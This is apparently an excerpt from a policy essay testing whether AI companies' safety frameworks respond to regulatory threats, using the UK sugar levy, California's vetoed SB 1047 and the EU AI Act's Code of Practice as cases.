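The predictions are about the text of safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several differences between them: how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often the company tests its models, how much margin it leaves between a test and a threshold, and what it commits to do about a dangerous model. Some companies promise only to pause development, while others would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A framework gets stronger if a change to any of these features binds the company more tightly, which adding new sections may not do.

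A British tax on sugary drinks is a useful comparison because researchers could measure how a whole industry prepared for it. The government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 18p a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 24p on drinks with more, and nothing on drinks with less. Fruit juices and milk drinks are exempt. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) tracked the drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019.

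The levy is an imperfect comparison because it was an announced tax with a fixed date, which gave drinks companies a stronger reason to act than a bill that may never pass. The levy also provides no evidence of what companies do when a threat weakens.

### Prediction 1: frameworks strengthen as the threat rises and weaken as it falls

In the toy example, a frontier developer's best framework strength is five times the probability of a law. If that probability rises from 20% to 60%, the best strength rises from 1 to 3. If the bill then fails, the best strength falls again.

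Companies should take time to respond to a threat of regulation, because each has to decide that the threat is serious and then get a new text approved by its lawyers and board. Scarborough and colleagues found no change in the share of drinks above the 5-gram threshold fifty days after the sugar levy was announced, but fifty days before it took effect, the share was about 20 percentage points lower than the earlier trend implied. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* notes that only Tesco and Asda had publicly announced plans to cut sugar before the levy was announced, and that many companies did so afterwards.

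The lag between a bill and a change in a framework needs a limit, because otherwise a defender of the theory could match any change to some earlier bill. A company can rewrite a policy faster than it can reformulate a drink, so a limit of one year seems generous.

Frameworks will probably weaken more slowly than they strengthen. A company can quietly drop a planned improvement, but it has to withdraw a published promise in front of its critics. Companies can also leave a promise in place and stop acting on it. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the oil industry promised significant funds for research on spill response. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, those commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed". Congress had passed an oil pollution law in 1990, so the threat of another one had presumably faded as well.

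The prediction fails if frameworks keep getting stronger through a long period when no binding rule is expected, or get weaker while one is approaching. A single exception wouldn't be decisive, because in Lyon and Maxwell's model an industry may sensibly stop trying to prevent a law once the law becomes fairly likely. Repeated exceptions would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

### Prediction 2: the most exposed companies respond most

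Suppose the law in the toy example would cost a particular company L instead of 100. The company's total expected cost is then

s² + pL(1 − s/10),

and the best strength is pL/20. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a company that would lose 150 raises the strength of its framework from 1.5 to 4.5. A company that would lose only 20, perhaps because the law barely applies to it, goes from 0.2 to 0.6.

Comparing companies this way helps rule out other explanations. For example, news about dangerous AI capabilities reaches every developer at once, so it can't easily explain why only the exposed ones changed their frameworks.

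The sugar levy gives this prediction some support. Before the levy was announced, 58% of branded drinks were above the levy's sugar threshold, compared with 35% of supermarkets' own brands. By February 2019, the branded share was 44 percentage points below its earlier trend, and the own-brand share only 9 points below. But supermarkets had already been taking sugar out of their own brands, so they had less left to remove. Small producers would have made a better comparison, because the levy exempts those that sell less than a million litres a year in the UK, but the researchers couldn't identify their drinks.

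The AI developers most exposed to a threatened rule are often also the largest, with the most capable models and the most public attention. A fair test must therefore compare similar companies that the rule would treat differently, for instance because one does no business where the rule would apply. If companies the rule would not cover strengthen their frameworks just as much and at the same time, the threat is probably not the reason.

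### Prediction 3: companies strengthen what the bill would require

A strong framework helps to stop a bill by making it look unnecessary, so it has to cover the measures the bill would require. If a bill would require outside audits, a developer can answer the bill's supporters by volunteering for audits. Testing its models more often would cost money without answering them. Even a company that expects the bill to pass has reason to start with the audits, because it will need them anyway.

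The drinks companies cut sugar mainly in drinks that the levy could cover. By February 2019, the share of those drinks above the sugar threshold was 34 percentage points below its earlier trend, compared with only 8 points for exempt juices and milk drinks, most of which also had at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. Scarborough and colleagues also found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams, which suggests that many manufacturers removed just enough sugar to avoid the tax.

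Two things complicate applying the theory to AI. Legislators sometimes copy what companies already do, so a match between a framework and a bill supports the theory only if the bill came first. Companies that fear their commitments will become law may also cover a bill's subject in vaguer terms, for example by adding a section on audits that doesn't say who will do them or when.

This prediction fails if changes to frameworks have little to do with the bills under debate. For example, if legislators are demanding audits and penalties but companies add detailed new thresholds for a risk that no bill mentions, some other influence is more likely to be responsible.

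### Prediction 4: a law pulls frameworks towards its minimum

Once a law has passed, a framework can no longer prevent it. Suppose the law requires a strength of 2. A company with a framework of strength 1 has to raise it to 2. A company that chose 3 to prevent the law no longer has that reason, and can save money by going down to 2. Frameworks should therefore become more alike after a law passes, as weak ones improve and strong ones stop improving or get worse.

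Own-brand drinks followed roughly this course. Only 7% were above the threshold when the levy began, and supermarkets made little further progress after that. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a later study of one large supermarket, found that the share of eligible drinks below the threshold kept rising gradually until March 2020. This is consistent with the prediction, because a drink that falls below the threshold late is only catching up with the others.

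But one law can also make further rules more likely. Canada strengthened its control of toxic substances in a new environmental protection act in the late 1980s, and Responsible Care became stricter afterwards. In 1993 the association required members to publish emissions data and audit their own compliance, and in 1994 it introduced outside checks. The act may have increased the industry's fear of regulation rather than ended it. Moffet and colleagues describe it as an enabling statute, a law that gives the government power to make rules later. The association argued that voluntary programmes "need to be backed up by a government willing to actually regulate".

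The threat explanation's prediction applies most clearly when a law has passed and no stricter one is expected for some time. It would be wrong if developers then kept adding burdensome commitments that went well beyond what the law required.

### Prediction 5: a threat of preemption weakens frameworks even while state laws stand

A developer may weaken its framework on the prospect of preemption, before Congress passes anything. Suppose a state law already requires a framework of strength 2, and a developer maintains a strength of 3 because it fears a stricter state bill. If the developer comes to think Congress has a 50% chance of overriding the states, the expected cost of the stricter bill halves, and the developer's best strength falls from 3 to 1.5. The existing law still requires 2, so the developer reduces its framework only to 2.

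The threat explanation predicts that the voluntary part of the framework will weaken first. Companies may also put off expensive preparations for duties under state laws that haven't taken effect, since those duties may never apply.

This prediction is less certain than the other four. A developer that wants Congress to override state laws may strengthen its framework to show that those laws are unnecessary, which is the opposite of the predicted response. And if Congress replaced state laws with strict national rules, developers might have more to fear than before. The prediction is strongest when the proposal would not replace the state laws with anything and no single company can do much to affect whether it passes. If developers keep or extend their voluntary commitments under those conditions, the prediction is wrong.

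### Other reasons for a framework to change

The most familiar alternative explanation is competition. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) cites the hypothesis that AI developers will race to the bottom on safety unless outsiders regulate them, which fits Lenox's point about cheaper rivals. If competition is the main influence, a developer should loosen its framework when a rival catches up or loosens its own, regardless of what legislatures are doing. Both explanations can be true, since competition may constantly push standards down while the threat of a law holds them up until that threat fades. A company that blames its rivals for a weaker framework may therefore be giving a true but incomplete explanation.

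Commitments may also become harder to keep as models improve. A promise to stop if a model can help someone build a weapon is easy to keep while no model comes close, but as models approach that threshold, keeping it could mean delaying a valuable product. Moffet and colleagues report a similar argument about pollution: once companies have made the cheap improvements, further ones cost more and more, and the government may have to step in. This account predicts that the developers with the most capable models will weaken their frameworks first, and that they will weaken the commitments that are about to apply.

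Developers also revise their frameworks as they learn. They wrote the first ones with little experience, so some tests were bound to be uninformative and some thresholds badly placed. Learning should strengthen some commitments and weaken others, for technical reasons that outsiders can assess, and these changes shouldn't reverse when the politics change. If a developer adds a commitment while a bill is advancing and removes it soon after the bill fails, learning is a poor explanation.

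Reputation is harder to separate from the threat, because bad publicity often leads to bills. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about the company, while people further away judged it by the image of the whole chemical industry. Dow therefore had a reason to improve its competitors' behaviour as well as its own. Reputation also affected staff. The association's president complained of the stigma employees faced just for working in chemicals, and one executive said Responsible Care "breeds happier people". An AI developer that needs to recruit people who worry about catastrophic risks has a similar reason to publish a strong framework, even after a bill is defeated. If reputation is the main motive, frameworks should change after scandals and resignations but stay fairly steady when legislation fails.

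Finally, a government may press companies to loosen their safeguards, for example by making this a condition of a contract. A company that no longer fears a law can still keep its framework, but this kind of pressure penalizes it for doing so. The effect should be greatest among companies that sell to the government, and on the commitments that officials dislike. But a government that wants looser safeguards is also unlikely to support binding safety rules, so the pressure will often begin just as the threat of regulation falls.

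The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for a company's framework in three situations.

| Explanation | A safety bill dies | A competitor loosens its framework | The company's own model nears a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | Weaker within about a year | Little change | Little change |
| Competition | Little change | Weaker soon afterwards | Weaker if rivals are close behind |
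| Rising cost | Little change | Little change | Weaker in the commitments about to apply |
| Learning | Little change | Little change, unless the competitor had good technical reasons | More precise, and either stronger or weaker |
| Reputation | Little change | Little change, or stronger to stand out | Little change while critics are watching |
| Government pressure | Little change, unless officials also object to safeguards | Weaker if officials are pressing both companies | Weaker if officials want to use the model |

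In practice these situations overlap. There are only about a dozen published frameworks and a handful of serious bills, and models improved throughout the period, so a coincidence in timing could easily look like an effect. The most informative cases are therefore bills that fail while little else changes and bills that advance just as competition intensifies. If frameworks weaken in the first case and strengthen in the second, the threat is probably the best explanation.

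## The first threat: federal action and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the state legislature had passed. No other American bill of 2023 or 2024 came as close to imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers. The threat of such duties had begun in Washington more than a year earlier, when the head of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate companies like his.

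### From licences to pledges

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. At the hearing, he proposed an agency that could "take that license away", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). This rule would have been very strict, because a company that lost its licence would have had to stop the licensed work. The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a new federal agency.

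The hearing imposed no rules, and Congress never created the agency. The Biden administration turned to voluntary pledges instead. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so the companies made their pledges knowing that the government planned to go further.

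The pledges committed the companies to little. The full text, in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applies the promises about particular models only to models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and every other product then on sale. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had said who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies promised to test their models but not to base release decisions on the results. Anthropic added that commitment in its first framework, published two months after the pledges.

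### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the pledges, it imposed a legal duty on frontier developers, but only to report. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). A company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department chose a different threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters,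 capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A company could obey the order without making its models any safer. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on testing, the company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. The reporting duty did not stop it from releasing a model even if the results were alarming.

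The order also used a separate law on economic emergencies to start work on rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. Relying on existing laws let Biden act without Congress, but a later president could also revoke the order without Congress's approval. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

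### Bletchley and Seoul

Companies were asked to do more at two international summits than under the order, but neither summit could compel them. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments signed a declaration that put no duties on companies. The law firm Freshfields describes the second, held in Seoul in May 2024, as an attempt to build on it.

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains a much firmer promise than anything in the White House pledges. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below them. But each company would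 choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. It also had to explain how outsiders were involved in checking its work "if at all", so it could comply by saying that none were. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. SB 1047 is unlikely to explain the first two, which came out before the bill was introduced in February 2024. Fear of Congress or European law could still have contributed.

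### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds rose only with inflation. Start-ups that spent less than these amounts on training therefore had no duties as developers under the bill, although they might have used models from companies that did.

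Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the attorney general the full one on request, review the protocol every year, and publish any material change within 30 days.

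The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*) summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of the protocol, but the bill also barred a developer, whatever it had promised, from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity.

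The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch and which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. This limit mattered to Meta, which lets people download some of its models, because it would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. Even so, the provision was unpopular. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained a shutdown requirement.

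From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. If a model escaped, acted on its own or was stolen in a way that made a critical harm more likely, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

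The bill protected employees who reported problems to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner. They needed only reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if nobody had broken any law. The bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies had to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and had to send them monthly updates on the investigation.

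### When the state could sue

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm. But the state could fine a developer for breaking the safety rules only from January 2026, and only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The state could fine a developer for silencing or punishing a whistleblower if this also broke California's Labor Code.

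Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model and then released it without doing the tests in its protocol. If nothing went wrong and no threat was imminent, the attorney general could seek a court order but not a fine. If skipping the tests then allowed criminals to use the model to attack a hospital network, the fine could reach $20 million, and the company would also owe damages. A court order that kept the model off the market for months might well cost such a company more than the fine.

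A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A strong framework at one company could therefore have raised the legal standard for its competitors. This would have reduced the temptation to leave safety to others, but it might also have given companies a reason to resent any rival that promised too much.

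### How the amendments weakened the bill

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described an earlier, considerably stricter version of the bill, which would create a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless the legislature removed that body and mostly limited the state to suing after a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent catastrophic risks, so officials might force companies to adopt the wrong ones. It said it had found many ambiguities in its own framework when it first applied the framework to a product.

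Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's changes in August, when the bill went through the Assembly's appropriations committee. The table compares the version that Anthropic criticised with the one that passed.

| Provision | July 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk |
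| Fines for breaking the safety rules | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division, but an existing agency wrote rules for auditors and a new board approved changes to the compute threshold |
| Prices for cloud computing and AI models | Rules on uniform pricing | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Required |
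| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The change to the fines was probably the most important. Under the July version, a company could have faced a large fine for an inadequate protocol even if its model had never hurt anyone. Under the final version, such a company risked only a court order.

The amendments weakened the bill but also made it more likely to pass, so they didn't necessarily reduce the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the July version would have cost a developer 100 and had a 30% chance of becoming law, while the August version would have cost 60 and had a 50% chance. The expected cost is 30 either way. The amendments did change which companies had most to fear. A company that already published and followed a good framework now had little to worry about, while one without a framework would still have to write and defend one.

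### Who supported it and who didn't

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds of members needed to override a veto.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI (2024) also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*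 (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks but not to any particular test, audit or penalty.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's call for a federal licence. But the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and trained workers. As Kwon described them, none would have required a frontier developer to do anything. OpenAI was therefore opposing a state bill in favour of a federal law that Congress was not close to passing.

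Of the companies that wrote to the state, Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. On the same day as Kwon's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic (2024) expected the cost of compliance to be manageable and doubted that Congress would act in time. It particularly liked the requirement to be honest about safety frameworks, since nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its own. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would have required competitors to do what Anthropic already did, though it may well have believed its own arguments.

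Meta's main complaint was about models that anyone can download. In a letter written before the August amendments, Meta executive Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a duty to meet standards that didn't yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that in their lengthy letters, Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about the whistleblower protections. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, broke with most of the industry on 26 August by posting on X that California should probably pass the bill.

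Trade groups argued that the bill was too early. NetChoice (2024) and others told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. This is the disaster explanation turned into advice that legislators should wait for an accident before they act. The objection is weak against a law meant to prevent the first accident, though it is fair to ask how anyone can write good rules for a harm that hasn't happened.

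Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter on 7 August that she "had not expected SB 1047" to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). If a well-informed member of Congress from California was surprised, some companies probably underestimated the bill until that summer too. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

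### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

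The first objection suggests that the bill covered too few models, while the second suggests that it demanded too much of the models it did cover. The bill's reliance on model size can't have been the decisive objection, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also used a compute threshold but placed much lighter duties on developers. The burden on large developers was probably a more important reason for the veto than his message suggests.

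Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also thought California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules to rest on evidence, and he pointed to the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. According to CSIS, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025.

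### Building blocks or blockers?

When the White House announced its pledges in 2023, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", and the fight over SB 1047 produced evidence for both.

The pledges' text suggests that they were meant as a first step towards law, since the companies intended to keep them only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) quoted Paul Scharre, one of the think tank's directors, as saying that the pledges must lead to binding regulations. In some respects they did. In July the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and in October Biden ordered developers to report such tests to the government.

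SB 1047 borrowed from voluntary frameworks even more directly. Wiener described it as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Anthropic compared the bill's protocols to its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. It cited its experience with its own framework as evidence that large developers could afford to comply. Without the voluntary frameworks, Wiener would have found it harder to show that the bill was practical.

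But companies can also use voluntary commitments to argue that a law is unnecessary. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter article about the White House pledges, said the pledges "could ease the pressure" for top-down control if companies kept them. A year later Kwon argued that federal policy was the better route, citing the pledges and the executive order among existing efforts. Kwon described the order as including voluntary commitments, although its reporting duty was compulsory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

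The evidence that voluntary commitments shaped the bill is stronger than the evidence that they stopped it. Legislators heard the argument that existing efforts were enough and passed the bill anyway, and Newsom did not mention the companies' pledges in his veto message. He did mention the federal government's voluntary guidance, so the government's non-binding measures may have done more to stop the bill than the companies' pledges did.

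The two roles are also compatible. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. Voluntary frameworks may therefore make it easier to pass a law but harder to pass one much stricter than the frameworks. If so, a company that can't prevent a law still benefits from writing a weak framework first.

### How serious the threat was

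The threat from SB 1047 was greatest between 29 August and 29 September 2024, when the bill needed only Newsom's signature. The table compares that month with the period just after the veto.

| Part of the threat | With the bill on Newsom's desk | After the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Uncertain but high, since only one person could stop it | No bill pending in California, though new ones were likely |
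| Strictness | Moderate: audits, court orders, and fines after harm | Low: a federal duty to report |
| Timing | Audits and the largest fines from January 2026 | The reporting duty had already begun, and any new state law was at least months away |
| Enforcement | An experienced attorney general but no specialist regulator | The Commerce Department, which could demand reports but not safeguards |
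| Risk of being overridden | Moderate: Congress could displace the law but seemed unlikely to act soon | High: the next president could revoke the order alone |

Even in September 2024, the threat was smaller than the lobbying might suggest. The bill's audits and largest fines were more than a year away, and companies that already had good frameworks expected to comply without much trouble. The bill would have mainly burdened developers that had no framework, or whose framework was too vague to check. If the threat explanation is right, these developers had the most reason to improve their frameworks in the summer of 2024 and to relax in October.

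Some threat of regulation remained after the veto. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a group that advises lawmakers, expected other states to copy the bill or do something similar in their next legislative sessions. "It's not going away," she said in *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Newsom had also promised to keep working on legislation. A developer looking a year or two ahead would still have expected a law, though a milder one.

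The veto can help test the threat explanation because the threat fell sharply in a single day, without any accident or sudden change in the technology. If that explanation is right, companies that already had frameworks should have made them stricter while the bill was advancing and loosened them after it failed. A burst of new frameworks in early 2025 would be much weaker evidence, because many companies still had to publish their first frameworks by the Seoul deadline, only four months after the veto.

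## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union had already passed a binding law for frontier developers when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies, including American ones, that offer AI models in the EU. Its rules for models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026.

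### Which models the Act covers

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, set a rough test for which models qualify. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

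The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models will cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047 and in Biden's executive order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

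The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attackers. The article doesn't mention a safety framework or specify when a company has to stop.

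These rules were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the most capable models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first have carried no penalties. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and on 9 December the negotiators agreed to keep them and leave the details to a code of practice.

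### What the Code requires

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

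A company that signs the chapter has to write a safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to define tiers of risk, describe the protections needed for each tier, and name the points in a model's development at which the company will run quick tests. The framework must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company has to approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after the release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. Every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

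Before release, the company must assess the model's risks in full. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, although an estimate can be as loose as "moderate".

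The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have underestimated the model. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market or recall it.

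The Code uses the same if-then structure as the early voluntary frameworks, but it is firmer than some of them because every signatory must set conditions for halting development. Like the Seoul commitments, it lets each company choose its own thresholds. The main difference is that the company must now justify its choice to a regulator.

For security, the company names the kinds of attackers it intends to defend against, including criminals and insiders, and adopts protections to match. It can skip this if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

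The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report must also include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

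The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident it covered. The Code's deadlines apply to initial reports, and the company must give a full account, including the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

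After release, the company must usually give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. If no independent evaluator took part in the formal tests, the company must explain why.

The public sees much less of signatories' frameworks and reports than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company may therefore have promised the AI Office more than its published framework shows.

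### What companies won during drafting

Early drafts of the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list of risks that signatories only had to consider. The final version partly reversed this by requiring signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it doesn't require them to define risk tiers for those risks.

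The final text also gives companies leeway in other places, such as by limiting their duty to publish and letting them replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same goal. It is hard to tell how many of these provisions came from lobbying and how many from ordinary redrafting. Companies didn't get everything they wanted. In July 2025, dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but the duties on model providers began on schedule.

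### What signing does

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every developer, whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets these duties, although the Code warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and to treat those that could not implement all of it immediately as acting in good faith.

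A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it complies with the law by other adequate means. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and accounting for the gaps, so the Code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

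Signatories can withdraw at any time, so signing is fairly low-risk. A company can receive lighter supervision and leave if the Code becomes too burdensome. But leaving would look bad, and the company would still have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

### Who signed and who refused

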